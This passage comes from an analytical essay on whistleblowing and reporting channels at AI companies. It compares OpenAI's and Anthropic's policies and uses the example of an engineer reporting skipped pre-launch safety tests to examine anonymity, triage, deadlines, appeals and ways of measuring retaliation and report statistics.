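A scope rule should also cover evidence. In a note accompanying its policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It forbids revealing trade secrets because of the technology's implications for national security, but preserves the right to make legally protected disclosures. It also lists taking documents out of the company's IT system as misconduct, unless the law protects this. That is a reasonable rule against leaks, but an engineer who wants to attach test logs to a hotline report may be unsure whether it applies. One sentence permitting staff to send evidence through the channel would remove that doubt.

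The standards again favour letting a broad range of people report. Terracol would accept reports from anyone who might learn of wrongdoing through their work, and ISO gives contractors, suppliers, investors and former staff as examples. The main argument for a narrower group is workload, which seems a weak reason at an AI company because contractors do much of the testing. If contractors make up a third of the testers but almost none of the reporters, they either don't know about the channel or don't trust it.

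OpenAI's policy covers interns and its "extended workforce" as well as employees. A footnote asks the extended workforce to go to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A staffing agency is a bad place to report a concern about a model, because it can't judge the concern and wants to keep the client. The first exception would let a contractor report the skipped tests directly to OpenAI, since an OpenAI manager stopped them, but a contractor might easily miss it. Anthropic's earlier policy seemed to AIWI to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate models, though AIWI wanted the exact coverage clarified.

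### Who receives the report

The people best able to understand a safety report tend to be the least independent. A line manager or head of safety can quickly see why a missing test matters, but may have approved the launch. A compliance officer is less likely to have a stake in the launch, but also less likely to know which scenarios mattered.

OpenAI wants staff to raise most safety concerns first in ordinary research, product and launch discussions, where the experts are, because resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". Staff who feel uncomfortable doing that, or who think the issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance at any time. Compliance then tracks the concern, brings in experts and reports back. This is a sensible division of labour as long as the experts Compliance brings in did not work on the launch. AIWI notes that the policy leaves unclear whether they come from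 inside or outside the company.

The company's lawyers are the most questionable choice to receive reports, because of the conflict of interest that LawAI described. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in Transformer, found the same fault in OpenAI's previous policy, which sent reports through the legal team. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, which advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports. OpenAI has since put Compliance in charge. AIWI welcomes the change but can't tell from the policy how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives.

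Anthropic sends reports to a specialist, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the scaling policy and should know at once whether a skipped test breaks it. But the officer also approves decisions to develop and deploy models, so a report about a launch may go to the person who approved it. The current rules therefore let staff choose another recipient, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer.

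Terracol recommends several reporting routes, including through line managers, with an impartial person or department in charge of the whole system. Whoever runs it needs independence and enough power and resources to act. A compliance officer who needs the launch team's permission to see the test records is only formally independent.

### Anonymous reports with two-way messages

ISO distinguishes open reports, where the reporter doesn't ask for secrecy, from confidential and anonymous ones. Open reports are the easiest to investigate because investigators can question the reporter directly. Anonymous reports used to be harder to investigate because an investigator who didn't understand a letter had nobody to ask.

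Two-way messaging mostly solves the problem of asking an anonymous reporter follow-up questions. An engineer opens the reporting site, preferably on a home computer, writes the report and attaches the evidence. The site doesn't require a name, and it issues a case number and a password. The investigator posts questions to the case, and the engineer logs in later to answer them. The conversation ends if the engineer loses the password or forgets to check for questions, so the site should show people when to log in again.

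OpenAI promises that it has no access to metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously through its hotline, the Integrity Line. It may use the line to ask the reporter for more information or even a meeting, and the reporter can refuse. Anthropic uses software from NAVEX for anonymous reports, according to AIWI.

The earlier comparison of costs shows why the messages matter so much. An engineer with $2 million at stake, a 5% chance of retaliation and a 10% chance of success had to value a change at more than $1 million for speaking up to be worthwhile. Suppose anonymity cuts the chance of retaliation to 1%. If follow-up questions keep the chance of success from falling below 5%, the threshold drops to $400,000. If the investigator can't ask anything and the chance of success falls to 1%, the threshold rises to $2 million, and the engineer would have done better to sign the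 report.

Software can't hide identifying details in a report, and a careless investigator can help the manager work out which of the five people who knew about the stopped tests reported them. Asking the manager why the tests stopped on day four reveals that someone has complained. Requesting the test records for the last several launches takes longer but protects the source better.

Company policies should also forbid staff from trying to find out who made an anonymous report, as OpenAI (2024) did. The main text of the 2026 policy has no such rule, though it promises to respect requests for anonymity and bans retaliation. A manager who asked around the team to find the author would clearly have broken the 2024 policy, but may not have broken the 2026 one.

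Confidential reporters need a different promise from anonymous ones, because the recipient already knows their name. OpenAI shares names on a need-to-know basis everywhere, but its promise to get the reporter's explicit consent before telling anyone beyond authorised personnel appears only in the policy's EU appendix. Terracol would require consent everywhere. A company that already has to ask for consent in the EU could do the same elsewhere with little extra effort.

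### Triage and conflicts of interest

Triage is the first assessment of a report, when someone decides its type, its urgency and who should handle it. ISO suggests considering the likelihood and severity of the harm, and its definition of triage includes "taking preliminary measures". For a report about a launch, the obvious preliminary measure is to pause the launch.

Sorting reports by subject sends each one to people who understand it, and sorting by severity puts the worst problems first. Reports about AI systems also need sorting by how soon the next irreversible step is due, because some decisions are hard to reverse. A company can't recall a model once it has released the weights for download. It can withdraw a hosted model after launch, but users may already have done harm with it. If reports regularly reach a reviewer after the launch they were about, the triage has failed, even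 if the company handles them well afterwards.

The triage officer also has to keep each report away from people with a stake in it. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report. The section on safety concerns contains no such promise, even though the experts who know a model best have often helped to build it. AIWI also found no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders.

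Under Anthropic's December 2025 policy, as AIWI described it, a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to the company's president. The current scaling policy requires that at least one board member receive such a report. This change does not necessarily make the channel more independent, because the president, Daniela Amodei, is a board member and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and could remain the recipient under the new rule.

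The rule also covers only the officer's own conduct. Under the same policy, the chief executive and the officer jointly approve the Risk Reports in which Anthropic assesses its models, and decide whether the assessment is good enough. A complaint about a rushed assessment may therefore concern both of them. A director who holds no executive post would be a better choice for both cases. Anthropic should be able to find one, since an independent trust can appoint a majority of its board.

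### Deadlines when a launch is near

Suppose the engineer reports the skipped tests on a Monday and the launch is on Wednesday of the following week. If OpenAI treats the report as misconduct, it aims to acknowledge it by the first Wednesday and should give an update within 30 days, which could be three weeks after the launch. If OpenAI treats it as a safety concern, neither deadline applies. OpenAI says only that Compliance helps to ensure "timely consideration" and will tell the person when the review ends. AIWI praises the two deadlines without mentioning that they apply only to misconduct reports, so an employee who relied on its assessment could expect too much. Anthropic promises to investigate "promptly" but gives no deadline.

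If there is a deadline for an update, the reporter knows when silence has become a reason to take the concern elsewhere, and the reviewer doesn't have to finish by then. A fixed deadline for finishing is harder to defend, because some questions about a model take months of research and a reviewer with a quota may close difficult cases early. The EU's deadlines would let reporters know when to go elsewhere, but they are far too slow for a concern about a launch next week.

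A better rule would tie the deadline to the decision. The company would have to answer a concern about a launch before launching, even if that meant postponing it. Managers will worry that anyone could then block a release by filing a report. A sensible version would therefore require a reviewer to check within a day or two that the report is specific and that the answer could change the decision. If the report failed either test, the launch could go ahead without an answer.

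*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) goes much further. It proposes that any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, with approval from increasingly senior people needed for a longer halt. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker can pull to stop a Toyota production line. Because someone might use the power for sabotage, she also offers an alternative in which staff request a pause and a risk team must rule on it quickly. She was writing about a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work, which would not lose customers to a rival during a pause. For a company, the right to request a pause is more realistic, and it would have been enough for the engineer.

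### Who decides, and on what question

When OpenAI receives a misconduct report, an investigator interviews people, collects documents and tries to establish whether someone broke a law or policy. The investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". This is normal for discipline, where somebody has to decide whether to issue a warning, but it could weaken a finding about a launch if that manager has a launch target.

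To review a safety concern, Compliance and the experts check only whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, they may take no further action. If not, they can take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation because the review is meant to help the company make the best safety decisions by giving staff another way to contribute.

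This can work for the skipped tests. The release document described the testing as complete. If the people who approved the release relied on that document, they lacked sufficient information, and the reviewer should send the decision back to them. Compliance can find this out without knowing anything about AI agents, by asking the approvers whether they knew about the six missing days.

If they did know and launched anyway, the review probably ends there, even if the decision was reckless. "Sufficient" is also a matter of judgement, and the experts may decide that four days of good results is enough. Still, this improves on the previous policy, under which OpenAI referred concerns about launches and research plans to the teams responsible for them, so a complaint could go to the people it was about.

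Anthropic asks a more definite question, whether the company has broken its own policy, and the consequences are firmer too. It commits to correcting a confirmed breach in proportion to its seriousness, documenting the findings, and telling the board promptly if the breach involves a material safety risk. It may also tell the public. The weakness is that the company writes its own rules and can choose to have fewer of them. The process doesn't help an engineer who has a strong case that a launch is dangerous if the scaling policy allows the launch.

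OpenAI's question is more useful for dangers that nobody anticipated, and Anthropic's for holding a company to its promises. Whoever handles the report could easily ask both, and send the case to a board committee if either answer is bad.

### How the reporter hears back, and how to appeal

Terracol would keep reporters informed throughout and give them real opportunities to contribute, since they often know the most about the problem. For example, if the reviewer has misunderstood which tests were missing, the engineer who reported the problem is most likely to notice, but only if someone shows the engineer a draft or at least describes the conclusion.

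OpenAI promises to communicate the outcome of a safety concern "to the extent appropriate". Under its previous policy, it offered feedback case by case and only to people who had given their names, so anonymous reporters are now promised more than before. Anthropic's scaling policy commits the company to telling its board about reports but doesn't mention telling the person who made one.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some things, especially the discipline of a colleague. Those reasons rarely apply to a safety concern, where the reporter wants to know about a model. A useful answer might tell the engineer that the approvers hadn't known about the six missing scenarios but have now seen the list. They will run two of the scenarios before launch, and another team ran the other four in March. The engineer might still disagree about the two, but could check the claim about March. If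 the answer is only that "the review process has concluded", the engineer has nothing to check and can't tell whether anyone read the report.

People who get no proper answer may take the problem elsewhere. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article has worked with many whistleblowers, and reports that almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before they approached the press or legislators. (A journalist never meets the people whose internal reports succeeded, so this can't show how often channels fail.)

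Neither company's published rules provide for an appeal. Anthropic's choice of recipients may let a persistent employee raise a concern a second time, but that is a poor substitute for a review of the first decision. Appeals take time, and some people will appeal whatever the answer. A company can limit both problems by allowing one appeal, on a short list of grounds, to directors who took no part in the first decision. Two grounds would cover most of what matters: the reviewer overlooked evidence or had a conflict of interest. If there is no appeal, an employee may submit the same concern as a new case or take it to a regulator.

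### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policy

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts and sent the company thirteen recommendations. In January 2026, AIWI judged that OpenAI's new policy met eight of them wholly or partly, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company.

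The figure of eight in thirteen includes partial fixes, so OpenAI had fully solved fewer than 62% of the problems. The assessment was also preliminary and covered only the text of the policy. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so it's hard to know how much they influenced the result.

Apart from independence and appeals, two of the gaps that AIWI names concern whether anyone can rely on the policy:

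- Enforceability. The policy has no binding language that would let an employee sue over a broken promise where no statute applies. It also gives no assurance that the company won't use attorney-client privilege to withhold its discussions of a report from a court, which could deprive an employee of the best evidence in a retaliation case.
- Monitoring. The policy contains no performance indicators and no commitment to report regularly on the channel to the board, the staff or the public.

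AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of this without writing it down. But employees must base their decision to report on what they can see, and AIWI expects that well-informed insiders may avoid the channel, especially if their report concerns senior leaders or a catastrophic risk.

According to AIWI, Anthropic was the first frontier company to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system, with both internal and external reviews, though it did not specify what it would measure. Anthropic's current scaling policy also commits it to an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers only procedure, so reviewers could confirm that the company investigated a report about skipped tests without judging whether the company's conclusion was right.

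### Resolving a disagreement or only recording it

Several US government agencies have dissent channels that let employees object to a policy or a technical decision. Hastings-Woodhouse divides these channels into reporting mechanisms and resolution mechanisms. Reporting mechanisms ensure that leaders know about a dissenting view but barely oblige them to respond. Resolution mechanisms are meant to bring the people involved to agreement. She recommends resolution mechanisms for AI, because agencies generally use them for technical disputes and the most important dissents about AI are likely to be technical.

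Her main example is the process for differing professional opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US nuclear power plants. A panel of three reviews the case, ideally people with expertise in the subject who are outside the dissenter's chain of command. The dissenter can stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case. Unlike a message system, a surrogate can sit in the room and object when someone misdescribes the concern. The dissenter can also appeal against the panel's decision.

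OpenAI's policy contains the main objection to all this. OpenAI warns that safety concerns can involve good-faith disagreement and that it may not resolve every concern to the employee's complete satisfaction. It asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, OpenAI says, disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. The objection has considerable merit. If two competent engineers disagree about four days of clean results, calling a hotline won't establish which of them is right. A company that convened a panel after every lost argument would also get very little done.

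But many disagreements that look like matters of judgement include factual questions that someone can answer. A panel could find out in an afternoon whether the approvers knew about the missing tests and whether another team had run them. If the dispute is about what the tests would show, the panel can order them, which would take six days and settle more than further discussion would.

The remaining dispute is usually about how much risk is acceptable, and here the comparison with nuclear power is weaker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years, which gives a panel a number to apply. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, AI has no comparable standard, and researchers can't yet produce a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A panel of three engineers also has no special authority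 to decide what risk the public should bear. That decision belongs with the board or a regulator, and the panel should ensure that they have the facts and the dissenter's argument.

A panel doesn't remove the danger to the person who uses it, either. Fear of retaliation has often kept government employees from using dissent channels, and retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. A small AI company may also struggle to find three people who understand the model and have no stake in the launch. It could bring in an outsider under a confidentiality agreement, or use staff from internal audit, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests for her government project.

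So a company can reasonably promise to resolve the factual part of a dispute and explain its decision on the rest, without promising that everyone will agree. If the engineer loses, the company should keep the dissent on file with the decision. It helps if the engineer has written down what the missing tests would probably have shown, because somebody can run them after the launch and check.

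## Checking that people who report are safe and that reports are acted on

Nearly every policy on raising concerns promises no retaliation. An engineer considering whether to report a cancelled test can't tell whether the company keeps that promise. The company may not know either, if nobody has checked what happened to the last ten people who reported something. Checking is mostly routine work, and little of it is specific to AI.

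### Asking reporters how they are doing

The simplest way to check whether people who report are safe is to ask them. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2023) says in *The Global Business Ethics Survey* that its earlier research found that the first acts of retaliation come within three weeks of a report, and that more usually follow over the next twelve months or longer. It would therefore be sensible to ask about three weeks after the report, even if the case is still open, and again at three, six and twelve months.

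OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) provides for one check on people who report, but it would usually come too late. In cases such as retaliation and harassment, the company "may reach out" 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. The typical organisation takes 28 days to close a case, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which pools data from the hotlines and case software that NAVEX sells. At that pace, the check would come 58 to 73 days after the report, at least five weeks after retaliation typically starts. The check is also part of the misconduct process, so the policy doesn't offer it to people who raise AI safety concerns.

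To check whether an engineer who reported a concern has suffered retaliation, a company should ask factual questions, such as who their manager is now, which projects they have joined or left, and whether they were at the last launch review. These are easier to answer than "Have you suffered retaliation?", which asks the engineer to accuse someone and to know that person's motives. The answers are more useful if the company recorded the same facts on the day the report arrived. The person asking should be outside the engineer's chain of command and should get the engineer's permission before acting on an answer, since a sudden intervention could reveal who reported. The company should also call people who have left, or it will miss anyone who was treated badly enough to leave.

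Anonymous reporters are harder to reach. The company can post the questions to the case mailbox, but in the typical organisation only 31% of anonymous reporters log in again, so most would never see the questions. When someone files a report, the reporting site can at least show them the dates of the checks.

### Comparing reporters' careers with those of their colleagues

People may not notice retaliation, or may blame it for a bad year that had other causes. The company's own records offer a second test. Suppose 10% of staff leave in a normal year, and 8 of the 40 people who reported something under their own names leave within a year of doing so. By luck alone, about four would have left. If each person independently has a 10% chance of leaving, the chance that eight or more do is

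P(X ≥ 8) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁷ C(40, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.04

So a company where reporting had no effect on anyone's career would see a result like this about one year in 25. That is enough reason to review each of the eight departures. It doesn't mean there is a 96% chance that the company retaliates. The calculation is also wrong if people leave in groups, for example because a rival hired half a team.

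Suppose the company has only 10 named reporters and 2 of them leave. The rate is the same 20%, but the chance of two or more leaving by luck is about 26%, which is too high for the departures to count as evidence of retaliation. The chance is 7% for three or more and about 1% for four or more, so four would have to leave before luck became an unlikely explanation. But if reporting doubled the risk of leaving, from 10% to 20%, four or more would leave only 12% of the time. A small company therefore can't show retaliation this way or rule it out. Forty reporters are better but still not many. With the same doubling, eight or more would leave in 56% of years, so the company would miss the problem nearly half the time.

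Most AI companies would struggle to find 40 reports from people who gave their names. At NAVEX's typical rates, a company with 1,000 employees gets 16 or 17 reports a year, about seven of them from people who give their names. Collecting 40 would take more than five years, and many of the managers would have changed by then.

The comparison leaves out anonymous reporters, because the company can't look up the career of someone it can't identify. It shouldn't try to identify them, since a manager who wanted revenge could use a list of people suspected of reporting. Anonymous reporters are more than half of all reporters in the typical organisation, and probably include many of the most frightened. If a manager guesses who wrote an anonymous report and pushes that person out, the departure is counted in the comparison group and makes ordinary turnover look slightly higher. A comparison that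 finds no sign of retaliation therefore shows at most that people who felt safe enough to sign their names were safe.

Named reporters may also differ from their colleagues before they report. Someone who already has another job lined up, or whose relationship with the manager has broken down, has less to lose by speaking and is more likely to leave anyway. Suppose 10 of the 40 reporters already had poor ratings, and people with poor ratings leave at 25% a year rather than 10%. The company should then expect five or six departures instead of four, and the probability of eight or more by chance rises from 4% to 17%. Such differences can also hide retaliation. If only star engineers dare to report, they may do better than average even after some retaliation.

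The organisation should compare each reporter with several colleagues who had the same job, level, length of service and performance rating before the report. Departures are a crude measure of mistreatment, since an engineer whose visa depends on the job may stay despite considerable mistreatment. The comparison should therefore cover ratings, bonuses, promotions and moves between projects. Because everybody gets a rating, ratings also give a small company more data than two or three resignations would.

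Someone has to link reporters' names to personnel records, which creates its own risk. The safest arrangement is for the personnel department to give the records of all staff to someone outside the company, who does the matching and returns only totals. Because the department hands over everyone's records, it doesn't learn whose careers are of interest.

### What an outside reviewer can find

It also helps to have an outsider read case files, because a company that investigates a complaint of retaliation is judging itself. In 2025, organisations in NAVEX's database upheld only 16% of retaliation complaints, the lowest share of its 24 categories, compared with 45% of harassment complaints. The low figure may be fair, because motive is hard to prove and some people will blame their report for a bad rating they would have got anyway. It may also mean that investigators are too lenient with managers.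 The percentage alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but an outside reviewer can form a view by rereading a random sample of the rejected complaints.

Case files also show whether reports marked "closed" have been resolved. Depending on the category, organisations closed between 15% and 25% of reports on the day they arrived. NAVEX warns that many of these are still under investigation in another department and no longer appear in the system the board sees. Across the database, 13.7% of the reports that investigators upheld led to no action. Among organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees, the figure was 35.9%.

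The security company ADT used to receive more than 100 allegations of fraud a year on its hotline, and before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately. An audit manager there later found more than seven calls over two years about a single theft scheme. The scheme had cost over $100,000, when following up the first call would have limited the loss to perhaps $7,000.

For an AI safety concern, the reviewer should look beyond the case file and check that the company did what it promised. If the company closed an engineer's case by promising to run the missing tests, the reviewer should ask to see the results. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers only procedure, so it might miss a broken promise. The reviewer should report to directors, since the head of compliance is one of the people under review.

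### Sending trial reports through the channel

ADT's hotline story comes from *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), a Harvard Business School study that tested corporate hotlines by using them. Eugene Soltes drew a random sample of 250 large and mid-sized US companies and sent nearly all of them four messages in random order over two months. The messages concerned manipulated accounts, a bribe, harassment and discrimination. Each described something that might be about to happen and asked what to do, which gave companies that took it seriously a reason to reply. He checked for replies after two weeks.

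A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a link to the wrong page or an email address that bounced. These were listed companies, which US law effectively requires to have an anonymous hotline for accounting concerns. Once a message got through, more than 90% of companies replied in time, which is some evidence against the common suspicion that hotlines exist for show. The worst replies were about the bribe, which companies that Soltes's model predicted to have weak internal controls tended to approve without asking for more information.

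The study probably makes the average company look better than it is, because Soltes left out small firms, which are less likely to have a compliance department. He also sent no follow-up messages, so the results cover only the first reply, not the investigation.

A company testing its own channel can learn more because it can see how a report is handled internally. A director or outside reviewer could submit a report claiming that an invented project has cut its safety tests nine days before launch. They would see how long a person took to reply, whether the report went to anyone with a stake in the launch, and whether the handler asked which tests were missing. Soltes found that his first drafts of test reports were too precise and well formatted to pass as real, and experienced compliance officers helped him make them more casual. He also gave up on phone reports because the person taking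 the call could change the content so much.

Trials take up investigators' time, and one that named a real manager would be unfair to that manager. Staff should know that trials happen, but not when, and the organiser should stop each one before investigators call anyone to an interview. Trials also can't show whether people who report are safe, because nobody can retaliate against an invented reporter.

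### Reading the channel's statistics

Most companies that measure anything count reports, and they usually compare their figures with NAVEX's benchmarks. The latest benchmarks cover 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees in total.

| | Typical (median) organisation | Middle half of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | 0.71 to 4.36 |
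| Anonymous share of reports | 55% | 30% to 72% |
| Anonymous reporters who logged in again | 31% | 19% to 42% |
| Substantiation rate | 44% | 28% to 62% |
| Days to close a case | 28 | 16 to 51 |

The ranges are so wide that being somewhat above or below the median means very little. How a company counts reports can also matter more than how its staff behave. Organisations that log only web and phone reports have a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, while those that also log emails and conversations with managers have a median of 2.36.

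Small companies should be especially careful when comparing their report volume with NAVEX's figures, because NAVEX leaves out any organisation with fewer than ten reports in the year. A company with 300 employees needs 3.3 reports per 100 employees to be included. This probably explains much of why organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees have by far the highest median, at 3.27 reports per 100. A 300-person AI company with four reports would seem to have unusually few against that median, but the data exclude other companies of its size with so few reports.

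A high share of anonymous reports may mean that people are afraid, but the share also depends heavily on how they report. At the median, 71% of web reports are anonymous, compared with 3% of reports made in other ways, such as in conversation or by email. Suppose a company gets 100 web reports, 71 of them anonymous, and then starts to log 100 conversations as well, three of them anonymous. Its anonymous share falls from 71% to 37%, even though people are no less afraid. Tracking the share over several years under the same counting rules is therefore more informative than comparing it with the benchmark.

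The **substantiation rate** is the share of closed reports that the investigation found to be wholly or partly correct. NAVEX leaves out cases closed for lack of information, which can raise the rate considerably. If a company closes 100 reports and finds 22 correct, 28 incorrect and 50 impossible to decide, its rate is 44% by NAVEX's method and 22% of all closed reports. A board given the second figure would be more likely to notice that half the investigations reached no conclusion. A very low rate may mean that reports are frivolous or investigations are weak, and a very high one may mean that people report only when they have proof. About a third of anonymous reports are found correct, compared with half of named ones, so anonymous reports are worth investigating.

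The substantiation rate is a poor measure for AI safety concerns because an engineer can be right to worry about missing tests even if the tests later find nothing wrong. If a company treats a high rate as a target, it will discourage the early and uncertain warnings it most needs. It would do better to count how many concerns led to another test, a delay or a changed decision. None of NAVEX's 24 categories is about AI, so there is no benchmark for this yet.

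The median time to close a report rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. Faster isn't always better, as the same-day closures show, and a month may be fine for an expenses fraud. For concerns about a launch, the useful figure is the share answered before the launch. In the typical organisation, people report eight days after the incident. If the tests stop nine days before launch and an engineer takes eight days to report it, the company has one day to respond. A company with five launch-related concerns a year can list them instead of calculating a share.

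### Why few reports can mean silence

Managers often see a low number of reports as good news. NAVEX Global (2018) describes many executive teams whose stated goal was to have no reports, and points out that a company can achieve this by not telling staff that the reporting system exists. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but independent research supports it.

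Amy Edmondson's classic 1996 study looked at drug errors in hospitals, and Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises it in detail. Edmondson expected better-led teams to make fewer errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals, where trained investigators spent six months looking for errors through daily chart reviews, visits and confidential written reports. Separately, she surveyed the staff about their managers and teams, and 159 of 289 people replied. Another researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed each unit and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes.

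The units ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per thousand patient days, and staff tended to rate their nurse manager more highly in units with more detected errors (a rank correlation of 0.74). Edmondson attributed this to staff in these units being more willing to report errors. The independent ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by error rate, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

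Correlations with good coaching by the nurse manager also support Edmondson's reading. The correlation was 0.79 for errors that came to light only because someone volunteered them, but 0.31 for errors that investigators could also find in the charts. This is what we would expect if good managers changed what people reported more than what they did. But with eight units, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with anything from a moderately negative relationship to a strongly positive one, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Edmondson also stressed that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors anyone detected. The study establishes that fear can cause a low error count, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

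In a much larger study, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used hotline data from more than 900 US public companies to compare how actively each company's staff used the system with the company's later legal troubles. They summarised the results in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A company whose system was one standard deviation more active had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, reports that the version published in 2020 also found fewer and smaller government fines.

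Stubben and Welch found that companies with busier hotlines faced fewer lawsuits, and found no sign that active systems led to more reports to regulators. If reports mainly reflected how much wrongdoing there was, those companies should have faced more lawsuits. Their explanation is that managers hear about problems in time to deal with them. That may be right, but the finding is a correlation. The companies with active hotlines were also older and more profitable, and in a subsample, those with weaker governance used their systems less. Good management could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits, in which case a badly run company wouldn't gain much by advertising its hotline. Lawsuits are a reasonable measure of failure for the complaints these hotlines mostly carried, about things like harassment, theft and accounting, but they are a worse measure for AI safety because a model can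 be dangerous for a long time before anyone sues.

So a company with few reports needs an independent way to find out how many problems there were. An AI company can use its test plans and release records for this, as Edmondson used patients' charts. Suppose a reviewer checks the last 20 launches and finds that six teams dropped planned safety tests, while the channel received one report about a dropped test. People knew about the other five cases and didn't use the channel. They may have settled the matter in a meeting, which is fine, and the reviewer can confirm that by talking to a few of them. If nobody raised it anywhere, the count was low because people stayed silent. The subjects of the reports can also show what staff think the channel is for. In organisations with very few reports, NAVEX finds an unusually large share about accounting, which may mean that staff think of the channel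 as a fraud line. An AI company with 30 reports about colleagues' behaviour and none about its models should check whether its engineers know that the channel takes safety concerns.

### How often people say they suffered retaliation

The most widely quoted rates of reporting and retaliation come from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative. For its 2023 survey, it questioned an online panel of 75,495 employees in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 65% of employees had seen misconduct in the past year, 72% of those had reported it, and 46% of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation.

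That last figure is alarming, but it has varied too much to be treated as a precise measurement. The US rate was 22% in 2013 and 44% in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Spotlight on ECI Research* reports that it reached 79% in the 2021 edition, but notes that the question had changed and suggests that employees had also become more aware of what counts as retaliation. The 2021 edition also gave a median of 61% for ten countries, yet the 2023 edition describes 46% as unchanged, presumably after recalculating the earlier figure. The newest US findings, announced in January 2025, show less perceived retaliation than in 2020 (Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2025). They also show that people who see misconduct are less likely to report it, which may partly explain the improvement.

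Retaliation rates also depend on who is counted. EY's *Global Integrity Report* found that only 16% of employees had faced retaliation or witnessed it. EY appears to count all employees, while the 46% covers only those who reported something. Multiplying the three medians above gives 0.65 × 0.72 × 0.46 ≈ 0.22, or about a fifth of all employees, which is much closer to EY's figure. Four in ten of the board members EY surveyed had faced or witnessed retaliation, so it isn't only a problem for junior staff.

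Self-reports can show how many people believe that speaking up hurt them, but not whether the report caused the harm. The belief matters either way, because colleagues who hear the story will think reporting is riskier. Self-reports also miss people who never learned that a manager had blocked their promotion for speaking up. The 46% figure includes everything from cold looks to dismissal, so it doesn't mean that our engineer has a 46% chance of losing $2 million in equity.

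The survey suggests that companies hear about very little of the retaliation that people perceive. If 46 of every 100 reporters filed a second report about retaliation, these complaints would make up nearly a third of all reports. In NAVEX's data they make up 1.2%. The two sources cover different people, and many of those in the survey told only a supervisor, but only a very large difference between the sources could explain the gap. A low number of retaliation complaints is therefore weak evidence that a company is safe for people who report.

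In the Initiative's 2012 research, 17% of people who went first to their supervisor experienced retaliation, compared with 27% of those who went first to higher management and 40% of those who went first to the hotline. These figures don't establish that hotlines are more dangerous, because people tend to go to their supervisor when they trust the supervisor, and to the hotline when the supervisor is the problem. The research also found retaliation against 12% of people who reported to one place and 80% of those who reported to six, but some of the second group may have kept reporting because the retaliation had already begun.

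### Whether internal reporting is the risky choice

According to AIWI, Kohn and colleagues found that internal reporters account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases. That share depends heavily on how many people take each route, so it doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous.

Most people report internally, so we should expect internal reporters to make up roughly 90% of retaliation cases even if the internal route is the safer one. Suppose 1,000 people report something, 950 inside the company and 50 to a regulator, and one in ten suffers retaliation on either route. There will be 95 internal cases and 5 external ones, so internal reporters make up 95% of the total. If going to the regulator is twice as dangerous, there will be 10 external cases, and internal reporters still make up just over 90%. A figure of 90% would be very worrying if half of all reporters went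 outside, because internal reporting would then have to be about nine times as dangerous.

Court cases are also an unrepresentative sample of retaliation, because they include only people who knew their rights, found a lawyer and decided that suing was worth it. People who went to a regulator may differ from the rest in all three respects. A proper comparison of the two routes would follow similar people with similar concerns down each, and the 90% figure does not come from such a comparison. AIWI has better reasons for its caution, including the gap in legal protection for people who report only internally.

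### What AI companies publish

As of mid-2025, no major AI company published any of the channel statistics above. AIWI reports that in January 2026 xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their reporting policies, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies named no performance measures. A company may have released figures since then, but employees would need to see them to be sure. AIWI suggests that insiders ask whether their company measures its reporting system's performance and shares the results before they decide how far to trust the system.

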